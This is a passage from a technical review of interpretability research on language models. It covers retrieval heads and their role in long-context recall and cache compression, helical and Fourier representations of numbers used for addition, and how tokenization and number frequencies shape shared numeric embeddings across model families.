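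Removing the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the planted-sentence task below 50 out of 100. Removing random heads lowered scores much less. When only the strongest retrieval heads were removed, a model often gave part of the answer, such as mentioning the sandwich but not the park. It gave a fluent but wrong answer, such as going to the beach, when more of them were removed.

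Removing retrieval heads also affected Mistral-7B-Instruct's performance on other tasks. It lowered the model's score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, while removing random heads had no significant effect. On three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, removing either kind of head had little effect when the model answered directly. When the model wrote out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought), removing retrieval heads made its performance considerably worse. The model missed information in the question, which it has to refer back to repeatedly as it reasons.

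*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images. Without its retrieval heads, the model's average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell by 38.8 points with chain-of-thought reasoning and by 24.3 points when it answered directly. Accuracy on direct answers probably fell further than in Mistral because these questions depend on an image in the prompt. The researchers also note that longer answers give the model more chances to make errors when the heads are missing.

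### Inheritance and replication

Some of the eleven models in the original survey are derived from others, so they are not independent cases. Llama-2-7B-80K is Llama 2 7B after further training on long texts, and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat is Qwen1.5-14B after training for conversation. Mixtral 8x7B presumably started from copies of Mistral 7B's layers. Wu and colleagues compared the retrieval scores of heads with the same layer and head number, and found correlations above 0.8 between base models and their derivatives. Further training therefore largely preserves retrieval heads, but these correlations are no evidence that another developer's model would have them.

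The correlation between families was below 0.1. The replication is that every family had a similar share of heads that met the same definition, and that removing those heads impaired retrieval. It is based on about six separate pretraining runs, two each for Llama 2 and Yi and one each for Mistral and Qwen1.5.

Wu and colleagues interpret the low correlation between families as a sign of different pretraining recipes. It is weak evidence for that, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so two models trained with the same recipe but different random starting values might correlate just as weakly. The low correlation is more useful as a baseline, since it suggests that the correlations above 0.8 come from shared ancestry rather than similar design.

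Newer models also inherit retrieval heads from the models they were built on. Li and colleagues found that 46 of the 58 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-VL-8B (the top 5%) were also in the top 5% of Qwen3-8B, the text model it came from. About three would be expected by chance. In Gemma 3 12B, 34 of the 39 top heads were the same before and after instruction tuning. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to models that also process sound. Head scores in the SALMONN audio-visual models had rank correlations of at least 0.97 with those in the vision-language models they were built on. The study covers 18 models, but several descend from others in the set, so they are not 18 independent replications.

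### Llama 3, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma

Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, tested four models on identical texts, each containing a secret passphrase of five random characters. A head counted as a retrieval head if, at the position where the answer starts, its highest attention fell on the sentence containing the passphrase in more than 10% of tests. This rule is looser than the original because the head does not have to attend to the exact token that the model generates. Every model from which Bayram removed heads had 100% accuracy beforehand.

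| Model | Heads that qualify | Share of all heads | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42 | 4.1% | no test | no test |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 4.6% | no test | no test |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59 | 7.5% | 58% | 100% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 87 | 8.5% | 0% | 100% |

The number of retrieval heads is less reliable than the effect of removing them. In checkpoints from OLMo 2's pretraining, Bayram counted about 100 retrieval heads for the first 2 trillion tokens and 300 to 449 after that. Those later counts are hard to reconcile with the count of 87 in the finished model. Bayram acknowledges that the counts vary with the length of the test texts and the threshold.

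Qwen's partial loss of accuracy may mean that its retrieval is spread over more heads. Ma and Okazaki (*From Interpretability to Performance*, 2026) applied the original score and found that high scores were concentrated in fewer heads in Llama 3.1 8B than in Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B. They kept the threshold of 0.1 for Llama but lowered it to 0.05 for the other two, and counted 40 retrieval heads in Llama and 79 in Qwen3.

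Ma and Okazaki then trained each model to prefer its normal responses to those it produced without its retrieval heads. On a benchmark with inputs of 128,000 tokens, Llama's score rose from 46.4 to 48.7, compared with 47.0 when they removed random heads instead. Qwen3's score rose from 44.7 to 45.6, but removing random heads gave 45.9. With shorter inputs, removing retrieval heads worked better than removing random heads in Qwen3 too. They suggest that other heads in Qwen3 and Olmo 3 compensate for the missing ones, which would be another case of self-repair.

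The evidence for Gemma comes partly from an experiment on rotary position embeddings, which rotate some coordinates of the queries and keys quickly and others slowly. The slow coordinates remain useful over long distances. When Bayram set the slowest eighth of the coordinates to zero in all the retrieval heads of Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell by 45 points. The same edit to other heads in the same layers had no effect. Editing half of the retrieval heads also reduced accuracy in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

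Li and colleagues also found retrieval heads in two sizes of Gemma 3. They searched only the layers that can attend to the whole text, because the others attend only to a window of nearby tokens. A Gemma 3 model therefore has fewer layers that could contain retrieval heads than a Llama or Qwen model, in which every layer can attend to the whole text.

### Scores based on the question

The original score requires literal copying, so it can miss a head that finds a passage which the model then paraphrases. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured how much attention the question pays to the relevant passage. If q is the set of tokens in the question, D the set in the relevant passage, and A_h(i, j) the attention of head h from token i to token j, the score is

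(1/|q|) Σ_{i in q} Σ_{j in D} A_h(i, j).

For example, if a question has two tokens that place 30% and 10% of their attention on the passage, the head scores 0.2. The model doesn't need to generate an answer.

Which heads count as retrieval heads depends heavily on the scoring rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 32 heads under the two rules had only 8 in common, and the top 64 had 32 in common. Random selection would give overlaps of about 1 and 4. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the top 64 heads from three separate sets of questions, all scored with the new rule, had at least 51 in common.

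Removing the 32 heads chosen by the new rule made Llama fail the planted-sentence task almost completely, but removing the 32 chosen by the original rule did much less damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues also found that removing 16 heads did more damage when the new rule chose them, but the difference was smaller when they removed 32.

They had changed both the rule and the texts, using real questions instead of planted sentences. To separate the effects of the two changes, they used the attention of 16 heads to rank passages by relevance and scored the rankings on a standard benchmark.

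| Heads chosen by | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, on planted sentences | 43.4 | 27.4 |
| Attention from the question, on planted sentences | 46.8 | 30.9 |
| Attention from the question, on real questions | 47.5 | 31.9 |

The scoring rule accounts for most of the improvement in both families.

A poor rule for choosing retrieval heads can also make model families appear to differ. Under Bayram's looser rule, Mistral seemed to have no clearly separate retrieval heads. Zeroing the slow coordinates in half of the heads selected by that rule lowered accuracy by only 20.5 points, and doing the same to control heads left accuracy at 58.5%. When Bayram chose the heads with a stricter copying score, the edit reduced accuracy to zero, while editing the control heads had no effect.

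Attention alone may not be enough to identify retrieval heads. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) compared heads that attend to the relevant image in vision-language models with heads whose output contains recoverable information about it. Removing heads that met both criteria reduced accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that met only the output criterion had little more effect than removing random heads.

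Heads with the same function can also have different attention patterns. *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chose 16 heads per model by their attention from the question to the answer. Removing them lowered the score on a set of long-text tasks from 82.5 to 54.4 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 71.5 to 44.1 in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing random heads from the same layers gave median scores of 79.3 and 64.2.

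In Llama and Mistral, the chosen heads resembled induction heads, attending to the token after a word that also occurred in the question. In Qwen2.5, they attended to the matching word itself. Ma and colleagues computed this attention without the rotary rotation and with the question separate from the text, so the patterns might differ in normal use. If the difference is real, the heads in Llama and Qwen perform the same function but locate the text differently.

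### Heads that change from token to token

Average scores don't show changes during a single answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the copying criterion to each generated token separately. The table shows how many heads copied at a typical step and how many copied at least once.

| Model | Heads active per step | Heads active at least once | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
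| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 | 1,024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 | 672 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 | 1,600 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 | 1,152 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 | 768 |

Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads at each step with the 20 heads with the highest average scores. They divided the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one set, and got averages of 0.18 to 0.46. These figures make the mismatch look larger than it is, because a step with only 6 active heads can't score above 6/20 = 0.3, even if all 6 are in the top 20. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that about two-thirds of the active heads at a typical step are in the top 20 in all five models. A stable core therefore seems to do much of the copying, and many other heads contribute occasionally.

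Removing the heads active at each step did more damage than removing the same average number of top-ranked or random heads. This is partly because Lin and colleagues first ran the intact model to see which heads were copying the next token, then removed exactly those heads. A fixed set, by contrast, always includes some heads that are idle at that step.

The top heads for finding text also depend partly on the text's length. In the vision-language models Li and colleagues studied, 71% of these heads were the same at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. But in Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the heads found at either length severely impaired retrieval at the other.

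### Smaller caches

When a model generates text, it caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Wu and colleagues estimate that the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up more than 50 gigabytes in Llama 2 7B. If only a few heads need distant tokens, the others could store much less.

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, developed a method based on this idea. They gave each set of keys and values a number α between 0 and 1 and mixed two versions of its attention output:

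output = α · (attention to all tokens) + (1 − α) · (attention to the first and most recent tokens only).

Training adjusted only the α values, on a task of recalling random words from a long text, with a penalty that pushed α towards zero. Heads whose α stayed high kept the full cache. This amounts to another definition of a retrieval head, based on how much the model's output changes when the head loses access to distant tokens.

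Many more heads qualify by this definition. Llama 2 7B needed the full cache for 25% of its heads to match its original accuracy on the planted-sentence task, and a Llama 3 8B model needed it for 50%. The method reduced memory use by a factor of up to 2.55 in models without grouped-query attention and up to 1.67 in models with it.

Grouped-query attention explains part of the increase from 5%, because a group must keep its full cache if any of its query heads depends on distant tokens. But Bayram's 47 retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B belong to only about 31 of the model's 256 groups, or 12%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the definition, since a head can use distant tokens to affect the output without copying any of them.

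Other methods vary the amount of cache per head. *Not All Heads Matter* (2024) allocated cache using a combined score for retrieval and reasoning, which worked better than the standard retrieval score. With space for 1,024 tokens, Llama 3 8B averaged 32.95 on a set of long-text tasks, compared with 32.90 for the full cache. According to *ChampionKV* (2026), some newer methods allocate cache based on attention to the current text instead of scores computed in advance. That may suit heads whose activity changes with the context.

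Ma and colleagues kept only compressed keys from their 16 heads, which took 290 times less memory than the full cache in Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, these heads selected 2,048 tokens for the model to read again. On texts of 128,000 tokens, this method scored 72.1 in Llama and 60.9 in Qwen2.5-7B, while the full cache scored 69.4 and 55.8. On texts of 32,000 tokens, the full cache was clearly better in both models. The heads did worst on chains of statements in which only the first contains a word from the question. They found that statement but never selected all five in a chain, although both models usually answered correctly when given all five.

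## Helical number representations and addition

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent each number by its position on a line and several circles, and compute sums such as 27+35 by rotating the positions on the circles. Another model family could represent numbers the same way but add them differently, so the representation and the algorithm need separate evidence.

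### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J every whole number from 0 to 360 and examined the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into repeating waves, showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it tracks the last digit, while a wave with period 2 separates odd from even. The activations also had a linear part, as the position of the activations for numbers below 100 along their main direction of variation changed steadily with the number.

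The two researchers combined these patterns in one formula:

h(a) = C · B(a), where

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

Here h(a) is the residual stream at the token for the number a, and B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on a. The matrix C gives each value a direction in the residual stream, and linear regression finds the best C for each layer. As a increases, the first entry of B(a) traces a line, and each cosine and sine pair traces a circle, completing one turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. A line with a single circle would make a helix, the shape of a spring, so the paper calls the line with all four circles a generalized helix.

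The choice of periods is partly a matter of judgement. Kantamneni and Tegmark included 100 because its wave was large and because people count in base 10. The peak at period 2 disappears if the analysis covers 361 numbers instead of 360. A peak also doesn't prove that the model can use the period, so the interventions matter more than the spectrum. Values along the main direction of variation jump at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. The addition tests therefore use only numbers from 0 to 99.

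### Adding by rotation

On the period-10 circle, each unit is 36 degrees. The number 27 lies at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees, after two full turns, and 35 lies at 180 degrees. Their angles add up to 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees. Every number ending in 2 lies at 72 degrees, including the sum, 62.

On the period-100 circle, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 35 is at 126. Their sum is 223.2 degrees, which is the position of 62. This circle would be enough if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring answers are so close together that a slightly noisy reading might leave every number from 60 to 64 as a candidate. The period-10 circle then picks out 62. The numbers 62 and 162 have the same position on all four circles, so the model needs the line or some longer period to tell them apart.

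Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the method that small networks learn for addition on a clock with 113 hours. They assign the steps to parts of GPT-J as follows:

1. The tokens for 27 and 35 each carry their own helix.
2. Eleven attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, possibly with help from four heads that handle both the inputs and the sum.
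4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the answer tokens. Five heads, mostly in layers 24 to 26, also write the sum to the output.

Step 3 is the hard part. Adding the two points on the period-10 circle as vectors gives a direction of 216 degrees, halfway between 252 and 180, instead of 72. To add the angles, the model needs something like multiplication:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

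In the example, this is (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use an identity of this kind but could not isolate it. They have good evidence about what these MLPs read and write, but have not explained how the MLPs perform the addition.

### GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 possible sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%. To test whether the helix affects the model's answers, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's activation with the one the formula gives for the original number. They measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The table shows the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J, and includes other tasks with the same kind of input.

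| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Main directions of variation | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| whether a is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

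For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation. Nearly all of this comes from the circles, with little from the line. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, the effect vanished, so the formula cannot fit arbitrary data. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream was about as damaging as removing the whole activation.

In the last row, the model only has to repeat a to solve x − a = 0, yet the helix recovers just 68% of the effect. The activation must contain information about the number that the formula leaves out.

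In Pythia and Llama, the helix at the first number also beat the alternatives in most comparisons. At the last position, where the sum should appear, a helix for a + b worked well in GPT-J and also worked in Pythia, but it was weaker in Llama. At some layers of GPT-J, it worked better than the 27 main directions of variation. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLPs are gated, meaning that they multiply two transformations of their input together.

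"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" finds the helical representation in all three models, but traces the Clock algorithm through heads, MLPs and neurons only in GPT-J. The paper takes the helix for the sum as compelling evidence that the other two models use the algorithm as well. I don't think it is, because if a model represents 62 as a point on these circles, any method that arrives at 62 could leave the same point in the residual stream.

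### The Fourier account from GPT-2 XL

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% right, then converted the output of each layer's attention and MLP into scores for the possible answers. For "Put together 15 and 93", one MLP raised the scores of all even numbers, and a later attention layer raised the scores of numbers with the right remainder after division by 5 and 10. Other outputs raised the scores of all numbers close to the correct answer, 108.

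They then filtered out either the slow waves, which give the approximate size of the answer, or the fast ones, which give its remainders.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The figures are accuracies after filtering. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but usually kept the right last digit. Without fast waves in attention, its errors were all smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly does the modular arithmetic.

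The GPT-2 XL result agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark about the circles but not about the algorithm, since in GPT-J the MLPs build the whole sum. Fine-tuning may have changed how GPT-2 XL adds. The filter also removes waves from attention's output, whether attention computed them or copied them from earlier MLPs. GPT-J's late heads copy a finished sum, so part of the disagreement may come from the method.

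Zhou and colleagues also showed that a transformer can learn to add without these waves. A GPT-2 XL trained from scratch on the same sums showed no fast waves and still got 94.4% right, with every answer within 2 of the correct one. GPT-2 small reached only 54% from scratch but 100% when it started with number embeddings from pretraining, so the waves greatly help a model learn addition.

The evidence from other models is weaker. The outputs of GPT-J and Phi-2 contained waves with similar periods, but the filtering experiment covered only GPT-2 XL. The weights of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are closed, so the evidence for them comes from their wrong answers, 87% to 100% of which were off by a multiple of 10. A rotation that gets the last digit right would produce such errors, but so would ordinary column addition with a forgotten carry.

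### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual MLP neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They reached the very different conclusion that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern. About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough for Llama 3 8B to do each of the four basic operations. One neuron, for example, is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For "226−68=", it slightly raises the score of 158, as do neurons with other rules.

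Researchers assigned 91% of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B to at least one type of rule, such as a range, a remainder or a particular last digit. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The drop was larger on prompts where the rule applied. In all the models tested, switching off neurons whose rules should apply to a given prompt lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with irrelevant rules.

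This is fairly strong evidence that neurons with narrow roles recur across families, but weaker evidence that the models have no algorithm. The researchers defined the types of rule themselves, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped enough with those the rule predicts. A rule such as "the first number is even" also describes the numbers on one side of a period-2 circle.

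### The same neurons on circles

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show how the two descriptions can be compatible in Llama 3.1 8B, the model where the Clock account fits worst. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that write to the part of the residual stream where the sum appears. Setting these neurons to zero cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero left it at 86%.

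The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds a vector in a fixed direction on its group's circle, scaled by an amount that depends on the two inputs. For 18 + 4, the vectors within a group add up to one that points to 22's position on the circle. The period-2 group has one neuron for odd sums and one for even sums. Individually, these two neurons look like separate heuristics. Without them, the model shifts probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

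So both accounts can hold at the level of neurons. They still differ on whether the neurons produce an intermediate sum that later layers read, or independently raise the scores of suitable answers. Feucht and colleagues tested this with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They copied the relevant part of the question's activations into an unrelated addition prompt. In over 60% of such experiments with months, Llama output the intermediate sum, here 6 + 8 = 14, or that sum plus 100. It never output a month. When they instead copied activations for 14 from an addition prompt into a month question, Llama output February.

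This is good evidence for an intermediate sum in Llama. It also makes Feucht and colleagues' result more informative than Quirke's tests of clock-time addition, where attention heads in three families failed to transfer a computation cleanly. The heuristics may matter more for larger numbers and other operations. Nikankin and colleagues used operands up to 1,000, and most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums of two large numbers. The 28 neurons apparently don't fully cover those sums.

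Llama's weaker fit may also be partly due to the periods of 20 and 50, which Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula leaves out. They chose the formula's periods using GPT-J. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they caution against assuming that other models share its mechanism.

A shared representation is not enough to infer a shared algorithm, as the months question shows. Llama represents the months on a circle of 12, which would suit counting six months on from August, but it adds in base 10 and then converts the sum to a month. The circle is absent from the last position at the layer where Llama combines the inputs.

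### Newer families and a missing exception

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) is the widest recent comparison of the representation, covering the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi-4 families. All eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies, whereas embeddings of random word pieces did not agree in this way. The researchers chose 63 because it was the highest cut-off at which all the models agreed, so the contrast with random word pieces is better evidence than the perfect agreement.

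They also built a probe that reads numbers as combinations of sine waves. In six models, it recovered numbers from ordinary sentences on topics such as medicine and cooking, usually with over 90% accuracy on numbers it had not seen in training. It was least accurate in the first and last layers.

Štefánik and colleagues also intervened on problems that the models got wrong. Moving the activations towards the wave pattern of the right answer corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. Because the researchers supplied the answer, this shows that later layers can use the pattern, but it doesn't show how a model would compute it.

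At least one model, OLMo 2 32B, is an exception. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found the wave structure in the embeddings of several open models, but not in its usual form in this one. Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, so their "almost perfectly universal" result does not cover it. Because the rest of its family fits the pattern, the exception is hard to attribute to the developer's general design.

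### Carrying digits in Qwen

GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 read each number in these addition tests as one token. Qwen reads and writes single digits, so it produces 62 as "6" and then "2", and must account for any carry before writing the digits to the right.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B with sums of three 10-digit numbers. In the last layer, the activations formed a cluster for each output digit, and each cluster split further according to the carry. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down to get the carry. If r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ that of the one after, and so on, the quantity is

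Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

For 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is therefore 1, and the first digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6. When Φ is close to a whole number, a little noise can push the estimate of Φ over the boundary and make the digit wrong by one. Errors tended to lie between the clusters, as this account predicts.

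Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a similar explanation, missed carries, for GPT-J's addition errors. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. If missed carries caused the low answers, those answers should have been more common when the units added up to 10 or more, but they were not. Instead, GPT-J's final scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, which also raises the scores of the numbers 10 above and below the right answer.

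The two models therefore seem to fail for different reasons, although both could use a period-10 circle for the last digit of a sum. Qwen3-4B must also handle carries, which rotation alone doesn't do. Tokenization may not fully explain the difference. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes earlier evidence of separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in some models that read three digits as one token.

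### Counting characters in a line

In 2025, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described another curved representation of quantity, in a Claude model. When text has lines of fixed width, the model tracks the number of characters since the last line break, and the activations for successive counts lie along a smooth curve, or manifold.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for this curve in five open families. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters per line and trained a linear probe to predict the count. They also checked how often each model predicted a line break where one was due. In the table, R² is the share of variation in the count that the probe explains at its best layer. The last column shows how consistently the curve turns in one direction.

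| Model | Line breaks predicted | R² (layer) | Steps in the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across sizes | 0.36 (6) | 58% |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 0.74 (3) | no figure |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 0.72 (6) | no figure |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no figure | 0.79 (5) | 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 (11) | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% across sizes | 0.49 (18) | no figure |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 (5) | 98% |

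The curve recurs clearly in Llama, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, but barely in GPT-2. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-410M predicted far more line breaks than the much larger GPT-2 XL. T-Tech suspects that the training text and its formatting matter more. The best layer was never among the first two, whereas Anthropic found the strongest signal very early in its model.

This curve makes about one turn over a whole line, with a fitted period of about 155 in the three clear cases. It is not the helix used for addition, because the fit does not use the periods of 2, 5 and 10. The turn is only modest evidence, since a smooth series of points often bends round when plotted along its two main directions of variation.

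As with addition, narrow components can together form the curve. T-Tech used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and found features that respond most strongly at particular counts, such as one in Llama that peaks near 62. In Llama and Gemma 2, the strongest of these features together reproduced most of the curve.

T-Tech did not test whether any of the open models uses the curve to place line breaks, and the table gives some reason to doubt that they do. The probe explains slightly more in Pythia-160M than in Pythia-410M, but the smaller model predicts only about half as many line breaks. It evidently represents the count but uses it less well than the larger model does.

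## What tokenizers and number frequencies contribute to shared number representations

Štefánik and colleagues found nearly the same wave patterns in the number embeddings of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi-4. All three families also tokenize numbers in the same way, giving every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, and learned from text in which some numbers are far more common than others. Either similarity could make the embeddings look alike even if the models had not learned the same things about numbers.

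### One token or three

Llama 3 encodes 365 as one token, whereas Qwen, Gemma and Mistral split it into digits. Llama 3's token for 365 is an arbitrary vocabulary entry that doesn't indicate that the number ends in 5 or comes just before 366, so any such structure in its embedding must come from training. A digit-level model gets the last digit directly but has no embedding for 365, so it has to use attention to bring information about "3" and "6" to the position of "5". Comparing the two kinds of model can test why families might represent numbers alike. If they do so because they have learned the same facts about numbers, the same structure should also appear in Qwen or Mistral, a few layers in and at the last digit. If the structure is only a by-product of having a thousand number tokens with uneven frequencies, digit-level models should lack it.

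Researchers can't run this test on the embeddings themselves. Qwen has ten digit vectors while Llama has a thousand, and Qwen uses the same vector for "3" in 3, 36 and 365. In Llama, too, a token's value depends on its position in numbers above 999. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234 becomes "123" and "4", while 123456 becomes "123" and "456". The token "123" stands for 1,230 in the first number and 123,000 in the second. When *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) used commas to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the right, the models became much better at addition.

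For longer numbers, researchers therefore compare activations at the last token in later layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, Štefánik and colleagues could identify a number's second-to-last token from the activations at its last token with 99% accuracy, but they could almost never identify the token five positions back.

### Peaks in raw counts

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on where the waves come from. They applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. These included transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that learn a vector for each word from the words near it.

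Peaks at the same periods appeared without a model when Fu and colleagues replaced each number's embedding with a count of how often the number occurs in a training corpus. The frequency of round numbers probably explains this. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) cites earlier research showing that round numbers are disproportionately common in language. If 20, 30 and 40 occur more often than their neighbours, the counts rise every ten numbers, which produces a peak at period 10.

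### Why a peak is not enough

A peak at period 10 might suggest that a model has sorted numbers by their last digit. Fu and colleagues proved that this doesn't follow. Take N numbers and group them by their remainder r after division by T. If μ_r is the average embedding of group r and μ is the average of all the embeddings, the total power of the waves that repeat every T numbers is

Φ_T = (N/T) Σ_r |μ_r − μ|².

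The power depends only on how far the group averages are from the overall average. If it is zero, every group has the same average, and logistic regression, the kind of linear probe they mainly used, can do no better than guess. The theorem states this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong, because a straight boundary can partly separate two groups with the same average if one of them is lopsided. A peak is therefore necessary for logistic regression to do better than guessing, but it is not sufficient, because the numbers within each group may be so spread out that the groups overlap.

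Their example places each number on a line:

e(n) = A · (last digit of n) + B · (number of complete tens in n).

With A = 5 and B = 0.03, every number below 1,000 that ends in 7 lies between 35 and 38, and every number that ends in 8 lies between 40 and 43, so a linear probe can easily read the last digit. With B = 31, the number 7 is still at 35, but 17 is at 66 and 27 at 97, while 10 is at 31 and 11 at 36. Numbers with different last digits are mixed along the whole line, so a linear probe gets barely more than 10% right. The power at period 10 is identical in both cases, because changing B shifts the average position for each last digit by the same amount.

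Whether a probe succeeds depends on a ratio,

max over v of (vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v),

where S_B describes how the group averages vary, S_W describes how numbers vary within their groups, and v is a direction in the embedding space. The ratio is large if there is a direction along which the groups are far apart and each group is compact.

Fu and colleagues found a real counterexample in an LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997. They trained it on the same text as a transformer, and its embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's. Its ratio, however, was about a hundred times smaller. To compare probes across periods, they used a score that corrects for guessing:

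κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

Scores are percentages, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. At period 10, the transformer scored 85.4, which corresponds to 87% accuracy. The LSTM and the raw counts were at chance.

Štefánik and colleagues found the same strongest frequencies in all their models. The LSTM weakens this evidence for a shared representation, because it shows that models can share peaks without sharing usable structure. The researchers' probes also recovered numbers left out of training, which is better evidence because peaks alone would not make that possible.

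It is also unclear whether uneven number frequencies always produce peaks. The known exception, OLMo 2 32B, was presumably trained on as many round numbers as the smaller OLMo 2 models, yet its embeddings barely show the waves. It still got 99.95% of additions right in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, so a model can add well without strong waves in its embeddings.

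### What the text has to contain

To find out what produces separable groups, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using the Llama 3 tokenizer. They changed one training property at a time. All versions had nearly the same peaks, but their scores differed widely.

| Change | Score at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
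| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Context cut from 1,024 tokens to 64 | 72.0 |
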